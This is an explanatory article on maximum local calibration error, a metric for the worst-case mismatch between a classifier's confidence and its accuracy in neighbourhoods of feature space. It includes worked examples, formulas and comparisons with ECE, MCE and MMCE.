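# Maximum local calibration error: measuring a classifier's worst-case reliability across subpopulations and regions of representation space

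## Calibration, and what an average over all inputs can hide

Maximum local calibration error (MLCE) measures how far a classifier's confidence departs from its accuracy in the worst neighbourhood of similar inputs. A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of an animal for a photograph, or "cancer" or "no cancer" for a tissue sample. Many classifiers also output a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that the label is correct. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021) proposed MLCE in *Local Calibration* because the usual checks on confidence average over all inputs, and such an average can look excellent even when the confidence is badly wrong for one kind of input.

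Confidence scores need to be reliable because people act on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that should hand control to a doctor when its confidence is low. Operators of language models similarly use confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, review it or generate a new one.

### Measuring calibration

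Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to input $x$, $\hat p(x)$ for its confidence, and $y$ for the true label. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence value $c$,

$$\Pr[f(X)=Y \mid \hat p(X)=c]=c.$$

If a classifier is calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 to be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and always outputs 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

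Nobody can compute the condition directly from a finite dataset, since confidence varies continuously and few cases share exactly the same value. The standard workaround is to group cases into confidence bins, such as all those between 0.8 and 0.9. The basic quantity is then the residual of a case, its confidence minus 1 if the prediction was correct, or minus 0 if it was wrong:

$$r_i=\hat p(x_i)-\mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

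A positive average residual means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. In bin $B_m$, the absolute value of the average residual equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy:

$$g_m=\left|\frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i\in B_m} r_i\right|=\left|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\right|.$$

Two summaries of these gaps are in common use. With $n$ cases in all, expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in proportion to bin size, and maximum calibration error (MCE) takes the largest:

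$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,g_m,\qquad \mathrm{MCE}=\max_m g_m.$$

*Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) introduced both for two-class problems. It used ten bins and compared the predicted probability of the positive class with the fraction of positive cases. Guo and colleagues compare confidence in the predicted label with the fraction of correct predictions, as in the version above. The two versions can give different numbers for the same classifier.

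Here are ten invented cases from a classifier that chooses among several labels, so that its top choice can have a confidence below 0.5.

| Case | Bin | Confidence | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.42 | correct | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.43 | wrong | +0.43 |
| 3 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.44 | correct | −0.56 |
| 4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.46 | wrong | +0.46 |
| 5 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.47 | correct | −0.53 |
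| 6 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.48 | wrong | +0.48 |
| 7 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.92 | correct | −0.08 |
| 8 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.94 | wrong | +0.94 |
| 9 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.96 | correct | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.98 | correct | −0.02 |

In the lower bin, the mean confidence is 0.45 and the accuracy is 3/6, or 0.50, so the residuals average −0.05 and the gap is 0.05. In the upper bin, the mean confidence is 0.95 and the accuracy is 3/4, so the gap is 0.20. ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, and MCE is 0.20. Four cases are far too few to establish a gap of that size. If the classifier had been right on case 8, the upper gap would have been 0.05.

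The choice of bins also affects the result. Equal-width bins, as in the table, can leave some ranges of confidence almost empty. For this reason, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of screening across several medical centres, uses 15 bins with equal numbers of images.

### How errors cancel

Suppose a classifier receives two kinds of input equally often and gives them all a confidence of 0.8. It is right on 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second. Out of 1,000 cases, 500 of each kind, it gets 475 + 325 = 800 right, so accuracy in the bin is exactly 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. Yet the average residual is −0.15 on the first kind and +0.15 on the second.

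ECE and MCE are both zero here. MCE is a maximum over confidence bins, so it can't separate two kinds of input that fall in the same bin. Someone who accepts every answer given at 0.8 confidence expects one error in five, but gets one in twenty on the first kind of input and more than one in three on the second. If a deployment receives mostly the second kind, the perfect average calibration measured in testing no longer applies.

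The gaps can be much larger than 0.15. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that gives a group of people a probability of 0.6. One subgroup could consist entirely of cancer patients while only 20% of another has the disease. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) imagines a language model that gives every answer confidence 0.8 and gets 80% right, where all the wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. ECE is zero, but the failures are completely predictable from the question. The average residual on the time-conversion questions is +0.8 (−0.8 in the paper, which subtracts confidence from the outcome).

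These examples are constructed, but there is evidence of the same pattern in real models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested twelve language models on four benchmarks. For each of the 48 combinations, they used training data to learn which regions of input looked overconfident or underconfident, then measured calibration in those regions on held-out cases. In 18 combinations, the worse region's calibration error, measured with a smoothed variant of ECE, was at least 0.06 above the overall figure. These regions held 41% of the test cases on average. Some combinations showed much the same overconfidence everywhere. All twelve were base models, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the frequencies may not carry over to deployed products.

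Pooling data from different places can also make errors cancel. The oral cancer study computes calibration separately for each held-out set of images, then averages the results. The disease is more common in some sets than in others, and pooling them would let overestimates in one offset underestimates in another.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration means adjusting a trained classifier's confidence scores using held-out labelled data. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw output scores by a single fitted number before converting them to probabilities, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the accuracy of the held-out cases in that bin. Isotonic regression maps old confidences to new ones with a non-decreasing step function, fitted to minimise squared error.

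These methods can work very well when judged by ECE. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of one image network from 16.53% to 1.26% with temperature scaling alone. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which studies newer model families, uses temperature scaling as a baseline, partly because general overconfidence or underconfidence can mask other differences between models. For histogram binning with $B$ bins and $N$ held-out cases, Naeini and colleagues proved that MCE after binning is at most $\sqrt{2B\log(2B/\delta)/N}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Ten bins and 10,000 cases give a bound of about 0.11 at 95% probability, and the bound shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows.

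None of the three methods corrects the confidence for the two kinds of input at 0.8. Each computes the new confidence from the old output scores alone, so two inputs with identical scores before the adjustment also have identical scores after it. The best single confidence for the mixed group is 0.8, which it already has.

Dey and colleagues make the limit exact by splitting the expected squared error of a confidence score into three parts:

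$$\text{squared error}=\text{outcome noise}+\text{information hidden by the score}+\text{mapping error}.$$

Outcome noise is the error that would remain even if we knew each input's true probability of a correct answer. The middle term, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues call grouping loss, is the variance of those true probabilities among inputs that share a score. Mapping error is the squared gap between each score and the accuracy at that score. Applying a function to the scores can change only this last term.

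In the running example, assume that all inputs of the same kind have the same true probability. The noise is then 0.1375, the hidden information is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the mapping error is zero, for a total of 0.16. If the classifier had initially predicted 0.9 for every input, the total would have been 0.17, and recalibration to 0.8 would have removed only the extra 0.01. The hidden term can also be the largest of the three. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives an example in which the true probabilities are all 0.9 or 0.1 and a perfectly calibrated classifier predicts 0.5 for every input.

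Experimental results are consistent with the algebra. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, predicted local crime rates and recalibrated the predictions with isotonic regression, which improved calibration on average but not on the worst-affected subgroups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved their language models' overall calibration, but helped less consistently inside the miscalibrated regions. Both methods often worsened confidence estimates that were already good.

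### Why nobody can check one input at a time

One way to avoid the problem with averages is to require calibration for every individual input. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) defines the pointwise calibration error as $|a(x)-\hat p(x)|$, where $a(x)$ is the true probability that the predicted label is correct for input $x$. But we can't observe $a(x)$. A photograph typically appears once in a dataset, with one label, and a single correct prediction at confidence 0.8 is compatible with a true probability of 0.95, 0.8 or 0.65.

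More photographs do not solve this. Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.8 on 10,000 different photographs and is right on about 80% of them. The classifier may have a 0.8 chance of being right on each photograph, in which case every confidence is exact. It may instead be certain to be right on 80% of possible photographs and certain to be wrong on the rest, with no pattern to which are which. Every confidence is then off, by 0.2 where the classifier is right and by 0.8 where it is wrong. The data cannot distinguish these cases because no photograph repeats.

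Zhao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for any test that uses a finite dataset to decide whether a forecaster is individually calibrated. If the test has some chance of accepting a forecaster, there is another data distribution under which the forecaster is badly miscalibrated on almost every input and the test is at least as likely to accept it. It follows that no training method can guarantee individual calibration either. The theorem covers deterministic forecasters that predict a numerical outcome, and it requires that no single input have positive probability.

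Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at a new input, such as whether a classifier's prediction is correct. The intervals must be valid on average over new inputs, whatever the distribution of the data. When inputs never repeat, any such interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, with the promised frequency. Unless the true probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, the intervals therefore have to be wide, and more data cannot shrink their width to zero.

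Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, showed that assumption-free intervals can become arbitrarily narrow only if the number of distinct inputs that make up most of the data is well below the square of the sample size. This is because below that level some inputs start to appear twice, and two outcomes for the same input carry information that single outcomes lack. With 10,000 cases, the threshold is around 100 million distinct inputs. A questionnaire with ten yes-or-no answers has 1,024 possible inputs, which is far below the threshold, while photographs and free text normally far exceed it.

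Zhao and colleagues randomise the forecasts, which gives a weaker kind of individual guarantee. The other option they see is to assume something about the true probabilities, for instance that they change smoothly from one input to the next. They warn that such assumptions are usually hard to verify and become less useful as the number of input dimensions grows.

### Neighbourhoods as a compromise

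Local calibration assumes that similar inputs have similar true probabilities of a correct answer, so the residuals of an input's neighbours are evidence about the input itself. Horowitz and Gal show that the calibration errors of two inputs can differ by at most the difference in their confidences plus the difference in their true probabilities of correctness. If the assumption fails, two inputs with the same confidence can therefore have very different errors. For two inputs at confidence 0.8 with true probabilities of 0.65 and 0.70, the errors are 0.15 and 0.10, and either is a fair guide to the other. If the second probability were 0.95, the errors would be 0.15 and −0.15, and their average of zero would describe neither input.

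One could instead measure calibration within groups chosen in advance, such as age bands or hospitals. Multicalibration extends this to a large collection of overlapping groups. Using neighbourhoods avoids the need to name groups but requires a definition of similarity.

An estate agent pricing a house faces much the same problem. The house has not sold recently, so the agent looks at sales of similar houses, comparing them on a few numbers such as floor area, number of bedrooms and distance to the station. A feature map likewise turns each input into a list of numbers (a vector) on which similarity is measured. The agent gives a nearly identical house down the road a lot of weight and a larger one across town very little. A kernel is a rule that assigns such weights, which fall as the feature vectors move apart. The bandwidth sets how fast they fall. With a small bandwidth, only the most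 similar houses count, and there may be just two of them. With a large one, the estimate is steady but drifts towards the citywide average price.

Local calibration is measured with residuals in place of the sale prices. Luo and colleagues take a weighted average of the residuals around a given input, counting only cases in the same confidence bin. For images, their feature map uses the internal activations of a trained neural network, since distances between raw pixels may mean little. A very large bandwidth gives every case in the bin equal weight, so the average equals the ordinary bin gap. If the bandwidth is very small, the average is just the input's own residual, which at confidence 0.8 is either −0.2 or +0.8 however good the classifier is.

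Between those extremes, the average residual can be near −0.15 around one kind of input at 0.8 and near +0.15 around the other. This happens only if the feature map places the two kinds in different regions, because if it mixes them together, every neighbourhood contains both and their residuals cancel again.

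## How local calibration error and its maximum are defined

The local calibration error (LCE) at an input is the size of the average residual among similar inputs with similar confidence, and the maximum local calibration error (MLCE) is the largest LCE at any input. Luo and colleagues published both definitions at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2022.

### Building the metric

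Each evaluated case has a confidence, a feature vector and a prediction that is either correct or wrong. We pick one input $x$ as the anchor point and call the set of cases in its confidence bin $\beta(x)$. Luo and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins for images, and five for a crime dataset that has only 500 cases for recalibration.

Without the bin, errors at different confidence levels could cancel within a neighbourhood. For instance, overconfidence of 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9 could offset underconfidence of 0.1 at a confidence of 0.5. But because bins have hard edges, two nearly identical photographs may not count as neighbours. With 15 equal-width bins, this happens if their confidences are 0.79 and 0.81, because there is an edge at 0.8.

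Each case in the bin then gets a weight from the kernel. Luo and colleagues use the Laplacian kernel,

$$k_\gamma(x,x_i)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert_1}{d\,\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature map, $d$ is the number of features, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between two feature vectors. Dividing by $d$ gives the average difference per feature. The weight is 1 when the features are identical, 0.37 when the average difference equals the bandwidth $\gamma$, 0.14 at twice the bandwidth and 0.007 at five times. The weight never reaches zero, so every case in the bin contributes.

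The weighted mean of the residuals $r_i$ is

$$s_\gamma(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\beta(x)}k_\gamma(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_{i\in\beta(x)}k_\gamma(x,x_i)},$$

and the two metrics follow from it:

$$\mathrm{LCE}_\gamma(x)=|s_\gamma(x)|,\qquad \mathrm{MLCE}_\gamma=\max_x \mathrm{LCE}_\gamma(x).$$

The denominator makes the weights add up to 1, which keeps LCE between 0 and 1. The absolute value has to come after the averaging, because otherwise even a perfectly calibrated classifier could have a large error. For example, a classifier that is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.8 has an average absolute residual of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

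Taking the absolute value loses the direction of the error. It's worth keeping $s_\gamma(x)$ as well, since overconfidence and underconfidence call for different responses.

Any input can be an anchor. In practice the anchors are usually the evaluated cases themselves, so each anchor's own residual is included in its average with a weight of 1, the largest possible.

The definition does not require the kernel to measure distance. Luo and colleagues note that a kernel equal to 1 for two inputs in the same named group, and 0 otherwise, gives the standard group-wise metrics.

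### An example with ten cases

The ten invented cases from the previous section illustrate the calculation. Six of them fall in the 0.4–0.5 bin, where mean confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.05. Suppose the feature map gives each case a single number: 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for the three correct cases, and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for the three wrong ones. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the calculation around case 1 is as follows.

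| Case | Feature | Residual | Weight | Weight × residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −0.58 | 1.000 | −0.580 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.56 | 0.670 | −0.375 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.53 | 0.449 | −0.238 |
| 2 | 1.0 | +0.43 | 0.135 | +0.058 |
| 4 | 1.2 | +0.46 | 0.091 | +0.042 |
| 6 | 1.4 | +0.48 | 0.061 | +0.029 |
| Total | | | 2.406 | −1.064 |

The weighted mean is −1.064 / 2.406 = −0.44, so LCE at case 1 is 0.44. The classifier is underconfident there. The three nearest predictions are all correct, but their confidences are below one half. At the other five anchors in the bin, LCE is between 0.22 and 0.40.

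Now place the four cases of the 0.9–1.0 bin at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, in the order 7 to 10. Their LCEs lie between 0.18 and 0.25. MLCE is therefore 0.44, compared with an MCE of 0.20, and it comes from the bin that looked better calibrated. (Ten cases could not establish any of this for a real classifier.)

### The quantity that the sample estimates

The formula above is an estimate from a finite sample. The corresponding population quantity replaces the sums with expectations over a random new case $(X,Y)$ with residual $R$:

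$$s^{\mathrm{pop}}_\gamma(x)=\frac{\mathbb E\big[R\,k_\gamma(x,X)\mid \hat p(X)\in B(\hat p(x))\big]}{\mathbb E\big[k_\gamma(x,X)\mid \hat p(X)\in B(\hat p(x))\big]},$$

where $B(\hat p(x))$ is the anchor's confidence bin. The population MLCE is the largest absolute value of this ratio over all inputs that can occur. With enough data in every neighbourhood, the sample LCE approaches the population value at all anchors at once, and so its maximum does too.

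Readers of the original paper may trip over one detail here. Luo and colleagues first define perfect local calibration with a different population formula,

$$\mathbb E\big[R\,k_\gamma(x,X)\mid \hat p(X)=\hat p(x)\big],$$

which conditions on the exact confidence instead of a bin and does not divide by the expected weight. Their sample estimator does divide, and so does the population quantity in their appendix, where they prove convergence. The informal theorem in their main text uses the symbol of the undivided version, but the proof is for the divided one.

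Dividing by the average kernel weight keeps the metric from understating large errors in sparse regions. Suppose the kernel-weighted mean residual around one anchor is 0.30 and the average weight there is 0.02, because few cases lie nearby. Around another anchor in a crowded region, the mean residual is 0.05 and the average weight is 0.5. Without the division, these anchors score 0.006 and 0.025, so the crowded region looks worse. With it, they score 0.30 and 0.05, though the score for the sparse region relies on very few cases.

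We can also write the population LCE in terms of unobservable pointwise errors. The expected residual at an input $x'$ is $\hat p(x')-a(x')$, where $a(x')$ is Horowitz and Gal's true probability that the predicted label is correct. So $s^{\mathrm{pop}}_\gamma(x)$ is the kernel-weighted mean of the signed pointwise errors around $x$. If every confidence equals the true probability, this mean is zero at every anchor and for every bandwidth. The converse fails because opposite errors within a neighbourhood can cancel.

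### Very large and very small bandwidths

As the bandwidth grows, MLCE turns into MCE. To see why, take an anchor and another case in its bin whose features differ from the anchor's by $\delta$ on average. The weight is $e^{-\delta/\gamma}$, which tends to 1 as $\gamma\to\infty$. A dataset has finitely many pairs of cases, so all the weights approach 1 together, and

$$s_\gamma(x)\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{|\beta(x)|}\sum_{i\in\beta(x)}r_i .$$

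The right-hand side is the ordinary average residual of the bin. LCE at every anchor in bin $B_m$ therefore tends to the bin's gap $g_m$. Each occupied bin contains at least one anchor, and the maximum of finitely many converging values converges to the maximum of their limits, so

$$\lim_{\gamma\to\infty}\mathrm{MLCE}_\gamma=\max_m g_m=\mathrm{MCE}.$$

Luo and colleagues prove this for any kernel whose weights all tend to 1, which includes the Gaussian. For the Laplacian kernel, we can also bound the difference between LCE at an anchor and its bin's gap. The difference is at most $e^{D/\gamma}-1$ if no two cases in the same bin differ by more than $D$ on average per feature. With a bandwidth of $\gamma = 100D$, it is at most about 0.01.

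At the other extreme, the neighbourhood shrinks to the anchor itself. Suppose that no two cases in a bin have identical features. As $\gamma\to0$, the anchor's own weight stays at 1 and every other weight $e^{-\delta/\gamma}$ tends to 0. The weighted mean at case $j$ then tends to the single residual $r_j$, and

$$\lim_{\gamma\to0}\mathrm{MLCE}_\gamma=\max_j|r_j|.$$

The absolute residual is the confidence $\hat p$ if the prediction is wrong and $1-\hat p$ if it is correct. With two classes, the confidence is never below 0.5, so if the classifier makes any mistakes, the limit is the confidence of its most confident mistake. With more classes, a correct prediction at very low confidence can have the largest absolute residual. For example, a correct prediction at confidence 0.05 has a residual of −0.95.

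This limit is almost unrelated to calibration. A perfectly calibrated classifier that makes 10,000 predictions at confidence 0.99 should get about 100 wrong, and any one of those errors is enough to raise MLCE to 0.99.

Luo and colleagues plot MLCE against bandwidth for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The value is 1 at small bandwidths and falls towards MCE at large ones. The ten invented cases follow the same course:

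| Bandwidth γ | MLCE | Anchor with the largest LCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | Case 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | Case 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | Case 1 |
| 2 | 0.21 | Case 8 |
| 10 | 0.20 | Case 8 |

At the smallest bandwidth, MLCE is the residual of case 8, a wrong prediction at confidence 0.94. At the largest, it is the gap of the bin that contains case 8. MLCE reflects the cluster of underconfident predictions around case 1 only at bandwidths in between. Any useful bandwidth has to lie in such a middle range, which depends on the features.

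Cases with identical features are an exception to the small-bandwidth limit, because their residuals are averaged together at any bandwidth. For a questionnaire with few possible answers, the limit is the largest average residual of any group of identical inputs in the same bin, which can be meaningful if each input occurs often enough.

### Why MLCE can be smaller than MCE

The worst neighbourhood can have a smaller calibration error than the worst bin, even though a bin is made up of neighbourhoods, as the following example shows.

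Suppose a classifier assigns confidence 1 to eleven cases, so they all fall in the same bin. It is right about the case at the origin of a five-dimensional feature space and wrong about the other ten, which lie at plus and minus one unit along each axis. The residual is 0 at the origin and 1 at the other ten points. The bin's gap is the average residual, 10/11 ≈ 0.909, and this is also the MCE because no other bin contains any cases.

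The summed feature difference is 1 between the centre and any outer case, and 2 between any two outer cases. Choose the bandwidth so that the first distance gives a weight of 0.5 (with the Laplacian kernel, $\gamma\approx0.29$). The second then gives 0.25. At an outer case,

$$\mathrm{LCE}=\frac{1+9(0.25)}{1+0.5+9(0.25)}=\frac{3.25}{3.75}=0.867,$$

and at the centre,

$$\mathrm{LCE}=\frac{10(0.5)}{1+10(0.5)}=\frac{5}{6}=0.833.$$

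With the eleven cases as anchors, MLCE is 0.867, below the MCE of 0.909. A larger sample would not change this, because the population values would be the same if the whole population consisted of these eleven inputs in equal shares. In this example, MLCE is below MCE for every bandwidth $\gamma$ above about 0.09. As $\gamma$ increases from near zero, MLCE falls from 1 to 0.857 and then rises towards 0.909.

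The cause is that the weights at each anchor are divided by their own total. In a table of these normalised weights, with one row per anchor and one column per case, every row adds up to 1, but the columns need not. The correct case in the middle is close to every anchor, so it receives 0.5/3.75, or 13%, of the weight at each outer anchor, compared with 1/11, or 9%, in the plain bin average. Its column adds up to 1.5, and each wrong case's column adds up to 0.95. The one correct prediction therefore pulls down every local average more than it pulls down the bin average.

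We can also see when this cannot happen. Let $n$ be the number of cases in the bin and $c_i$ the column total for case $i$. Averaging the signed local errors over all anchors in the bin gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{x}s_\gamma(x)=\frac1n\sum_i c_i\,r_i .$$

The kernel is symmetric, so if all anchors have the same total kernel weight before normalisation, every $c_i$ is 1. The right-hand side is then the bin's average residual, and at least one local error must be as large as that average in absolute value. If the total weights are equal in the bin with the largest gap, MLCE is at least MCE. They normally differ, because real feature spaces have crowded and empty parts.

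Luo and colleagues' results show a sign of this in real data. In the ImageNet bin with the largest ordinary gap, the gap was 0.0746 but the average LCE of the images was 0.0629. If the column totals had been equal, the average LCE could not have been smaller than the gap. A low MLCE therefore does not guarantee a low MCE, and an evaluation should report both.

### Errors in the other classes

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, distinguishes three calibration requirements for classifiers with several classes. Confidence calibration concerns only the probability of the top class. Class-wise calibration requires the probabilities for each class, taken separately, to match that class's frequency. Multiclass calibration, also called strong calibration, requires the probabilities for all classes to match their frequencies jointly. LCE as Luo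 and colleagues define it measures confidence calibration, because its residual concerns only the predicted label.

The difference can matter a great deal in medicine. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, compare two predictions for tumour grades 1 to 4, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3). Both have confidence 0.5 in grade 1, but the second gives an aggressive tumour of grade 3 or 4 twice the probability. If a classifier outputs the first prediction for a whole neighbourhood of tissue samples where the true frequencies match the second, it is right half the time at confidence 0.5, so its LCE is zero. But it gives a grade 4 tumour a probability of 10% when the true frequency is 30%.

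Because the residual is a scalar, errors on different labels can also cancel. If a classifier labels half the cases in a neighbourhood "wolf" and the other half "husky", all at confidence 0.8, and is right on 65% of the "wolf" cases and 95% of the "husky" cases, LCE is again zero.

Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, extend the metric to cover every class. They replace the scalar residual with the vector $\mathbf p_j-\mathbf y_j$, where $\mathbf p_j$ lists the predicted probabilities for case $j$, and $\mathbf y_j$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. With $b(i)$ for the set of cases in the same bin as anchor $i$, the local error is

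$$E_i=\left\lVert\frac{\sum_{j\in b(i)}k_\gamma(x_i,x_j)\,(\mathbf p_j-\mathbf y_j)}{\sum_{j\in b(i)}k_\gamma(x_i,x_j)}\right\rVert_1,$$

and for $C$ classes and $n$ cases,

$$\text{average LCE}=\frac{1}{C\,n}\sum_i E_i,\qquad \mathrm{MLCE}=\max_i E_i .$$

In the tumour example, the average residual vector is (0, 0.2, 0, −0.2), so $E_i$ is 0.4 where the confidence-only LCE was zero.

$E_i$ can be as large as 2, which happens when a classifier puts all its probability on one wrong class. The average LCE and the MLCE are on different scales because the formula for the average divides by the number of classes and the formula for the maximum does not. If a ten-class classifier had an error of 0.4 at every anchor, its average LCE would be 0.04 and its MLCE 0.4. The vector and scalar versions of MLCE are also on different scales. For two classes, when all cases in the bin have the same predicted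 label, the vector version is twice the scalar version.

The full vector formula also needs bins over the whole list of probabilities, and the number of bins grows rapidly as classes are added. In their experiments, Barbera and colleagues therefore report MLCE values from a simpler class-wise calculation. For each class, they sort the cases into 15 bins by the probability of that class and drop any bin with fewer than 20 cases. Within the remaining bins, they compare kernel-weighted predictions with kernel-weighted labels, using a bandwidth of 10. They then combine the average errors of the classes, weighting each class by how common it is.

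Barbera and colleagues' formal definition of "multiclass local calibration" also differs from LCE. It compares an input's prediction with the label frequencies among its neighbours, without restricting the neighbours to one bin. Suppose that many inputs lie at almost the same place in feature space. Half get a probability of 0.9 for some class and half get 0.5, and both probabilities are exactly right. The frequency in the neighbourhood is 0.7, so under this definition every prediction is off by 0.2 for that class. LCE puts the two halves in separate bins and shows no error in either, apart from sampling noise. Barbera and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires agreement with the local estimate at a chosen bandwidth, not with the true probabilities.

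### Maximum mean calibration error is a different metric

Lane's review covers 82 major calibration metrics, and some of their names are easy to confuse. The one most likely to be mistaken for MLCE is the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, designed as a penalty to add to the loss while training a network. It also combines residuals with a kernel, but the kernel compares only the confidences of two cases. For $m$ cases, its square is

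$$\mathrm{MMCE}^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}r_i\,r_j\,k\big(\hat p(x_i),\hat p(x_j)\big),\qquad k(p,p')=e^{-|p-p'|/0.4}.$$

(Kumar and colleagues subtract confidence from correctness, which reverses the sign of each residual but leaves the products unchanged.)

The word "maximum" also means something else here. In MLCE, it is a maximum over places in feature space. In MMCE, it is a maximum over functions $h$ of the confidence:

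$$\mathrm{MMCE}=\sup_{h}\;\mathbb E\big[(\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]-\hat p)\,h(\hat p)\big],$$

where $h$ ranges over a set of smooth functions of limited size that the kernel determines. If confidence exceeds accuracy in some range, a function $h$ concentrated on that range picks up the discrepancy. Kumar and colleagues prove that for suitable kernels, including this one, MMCE is zero exactly when the classifier is calibrated in the ordinary, average sense. They also show that with this kernel it never exceeds the population ECE.

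MMCE therefore cannot detect the errors that MLCE is meant to find. In the previous section's example, both kinds of input have confidence 0.8, so the kernel is 1 for every pair and MMCE is the absolute value of the overall mean residual, which is zero. LCE can still be about 0.15 around each kind.

Widmann and colleagues generalise MMCE to the kernel calibration error, which compares whole lists of predicted probabilities. It can detect the misjudged tumour grades because it no longer leaves out the errors in the second and fourth classes. But its kernel still takes only predictions as input, so if two groups of patients have the same predicted probabilities and opposite errors, those errors cancel, as they do in ECE.

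## What the maximum shows that the average does not

Average LCE measures how far off a classifier's confidence is around a typical input, and MLCE measures the same error around the worst one. Two classifiers can have the same average LCE but very different MLCEs.

Suppose two classifiers each label 10,000 X-rays, always with confidence 0.9. A is right on 88% of every kind of X-ray. B is right on only 40% of the 400 X-rays from one old scanner, and on 90% of the rest. Assume that the feature map separates these 400 images well from the others, and that every neighbourhood has enough images to make sampling error negligible. For A, LCE is 0.02 everywhere. For B, it is 0.50 around the old scanner's images and zero elsewhere, so its average is also 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.02.

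A and B each make 1,200 mistakes (960 + 240 for B). Both have an accuracy of 0.88, so ECE and MCE are 0.02 for both. Only MLCE differs, at 0.02 for A and 0.50 for B.

The two classifiers need different corrections. Lowering every confidence to 0.88 makes A perfectly calibrated. The same change brings B's ECE to zero but nearly doubles its average LCE, from 0.02 to 0.038. B is still overconfident by 0.48 on the old scanner's images and is now underconfident by 0.02 on the other 9,600.

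MLCE also doesn't depend on how common the worst region is. If a hospital takes 20% of its X-rays with the old scanner, B's average LCE at that hospital is 0.10, five times the value in testing. B's MLCE is 0.50 both in testing and at the hospital, as long as the region contains the same kind of images in both.

The drawback is that MLCE gives no idea how many inputs are affected. A classifier C that is off by 0.50 on just 10 of the 10,000 images, and exact on the rest, has the same MLCE as B. The average and the maximum together do set limits. If $\bar E$ is the average LCE and $M$ the maximum, then for any tolerance $t$ below $M$,

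$$\frac{\bar E-t}{M-t}\;\le\;\text{share of inputs with LCE above }t\;\le\;\frac{\bar E}{t}.$$

For B, this means at most 20% of inputs have an LCE above 0.10 and at least 2% have one above 0.01. The true share is 4% in both cases.

Luo and colleagues use MLCE in their main experiments because they are interested in the worst case. They also take a lower maximum as a sign that LCE is lower across the whole dataset, which does not follow. A classifier D that is off by 0.10 everywhere has a much lower maximum than B and five times the average. (For their own recalibration method, LoRe, they plot average LCE separately, and it is indeed lower at most bandwidths.)

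### Maps of local error on ImageNet

Luo and colleagues computed LCE at every image in the ImageNet validation set for the ResNet-50 classifier. They took 2,048 features per image from Inception-v3, another image network, and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together. This let them plot LCE as a surface over a flat map. They used a bandwidth of 0.2 and plotted the confidence bins with the smallest and the largest ordinary gap.

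In the bin with the smallest gap, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.0061, but the average LCE was 0.0411, nearly seven times as much. For almost every image, LCE was larger than the whole bin's gap. We would expect this if the classifier were overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others, and these errors cancelled in the bin average.

In the bin with the largest gap, the gap (0.0746) is so close to the average LCE (0.0629) that little error can have cancelled between regions. Most regions there probably err in the same direction, and ordinary recalibration can reduce that kind of error. It would not remove all of it, because the map also has a distinct cluster of images with higher LCE than the rest.

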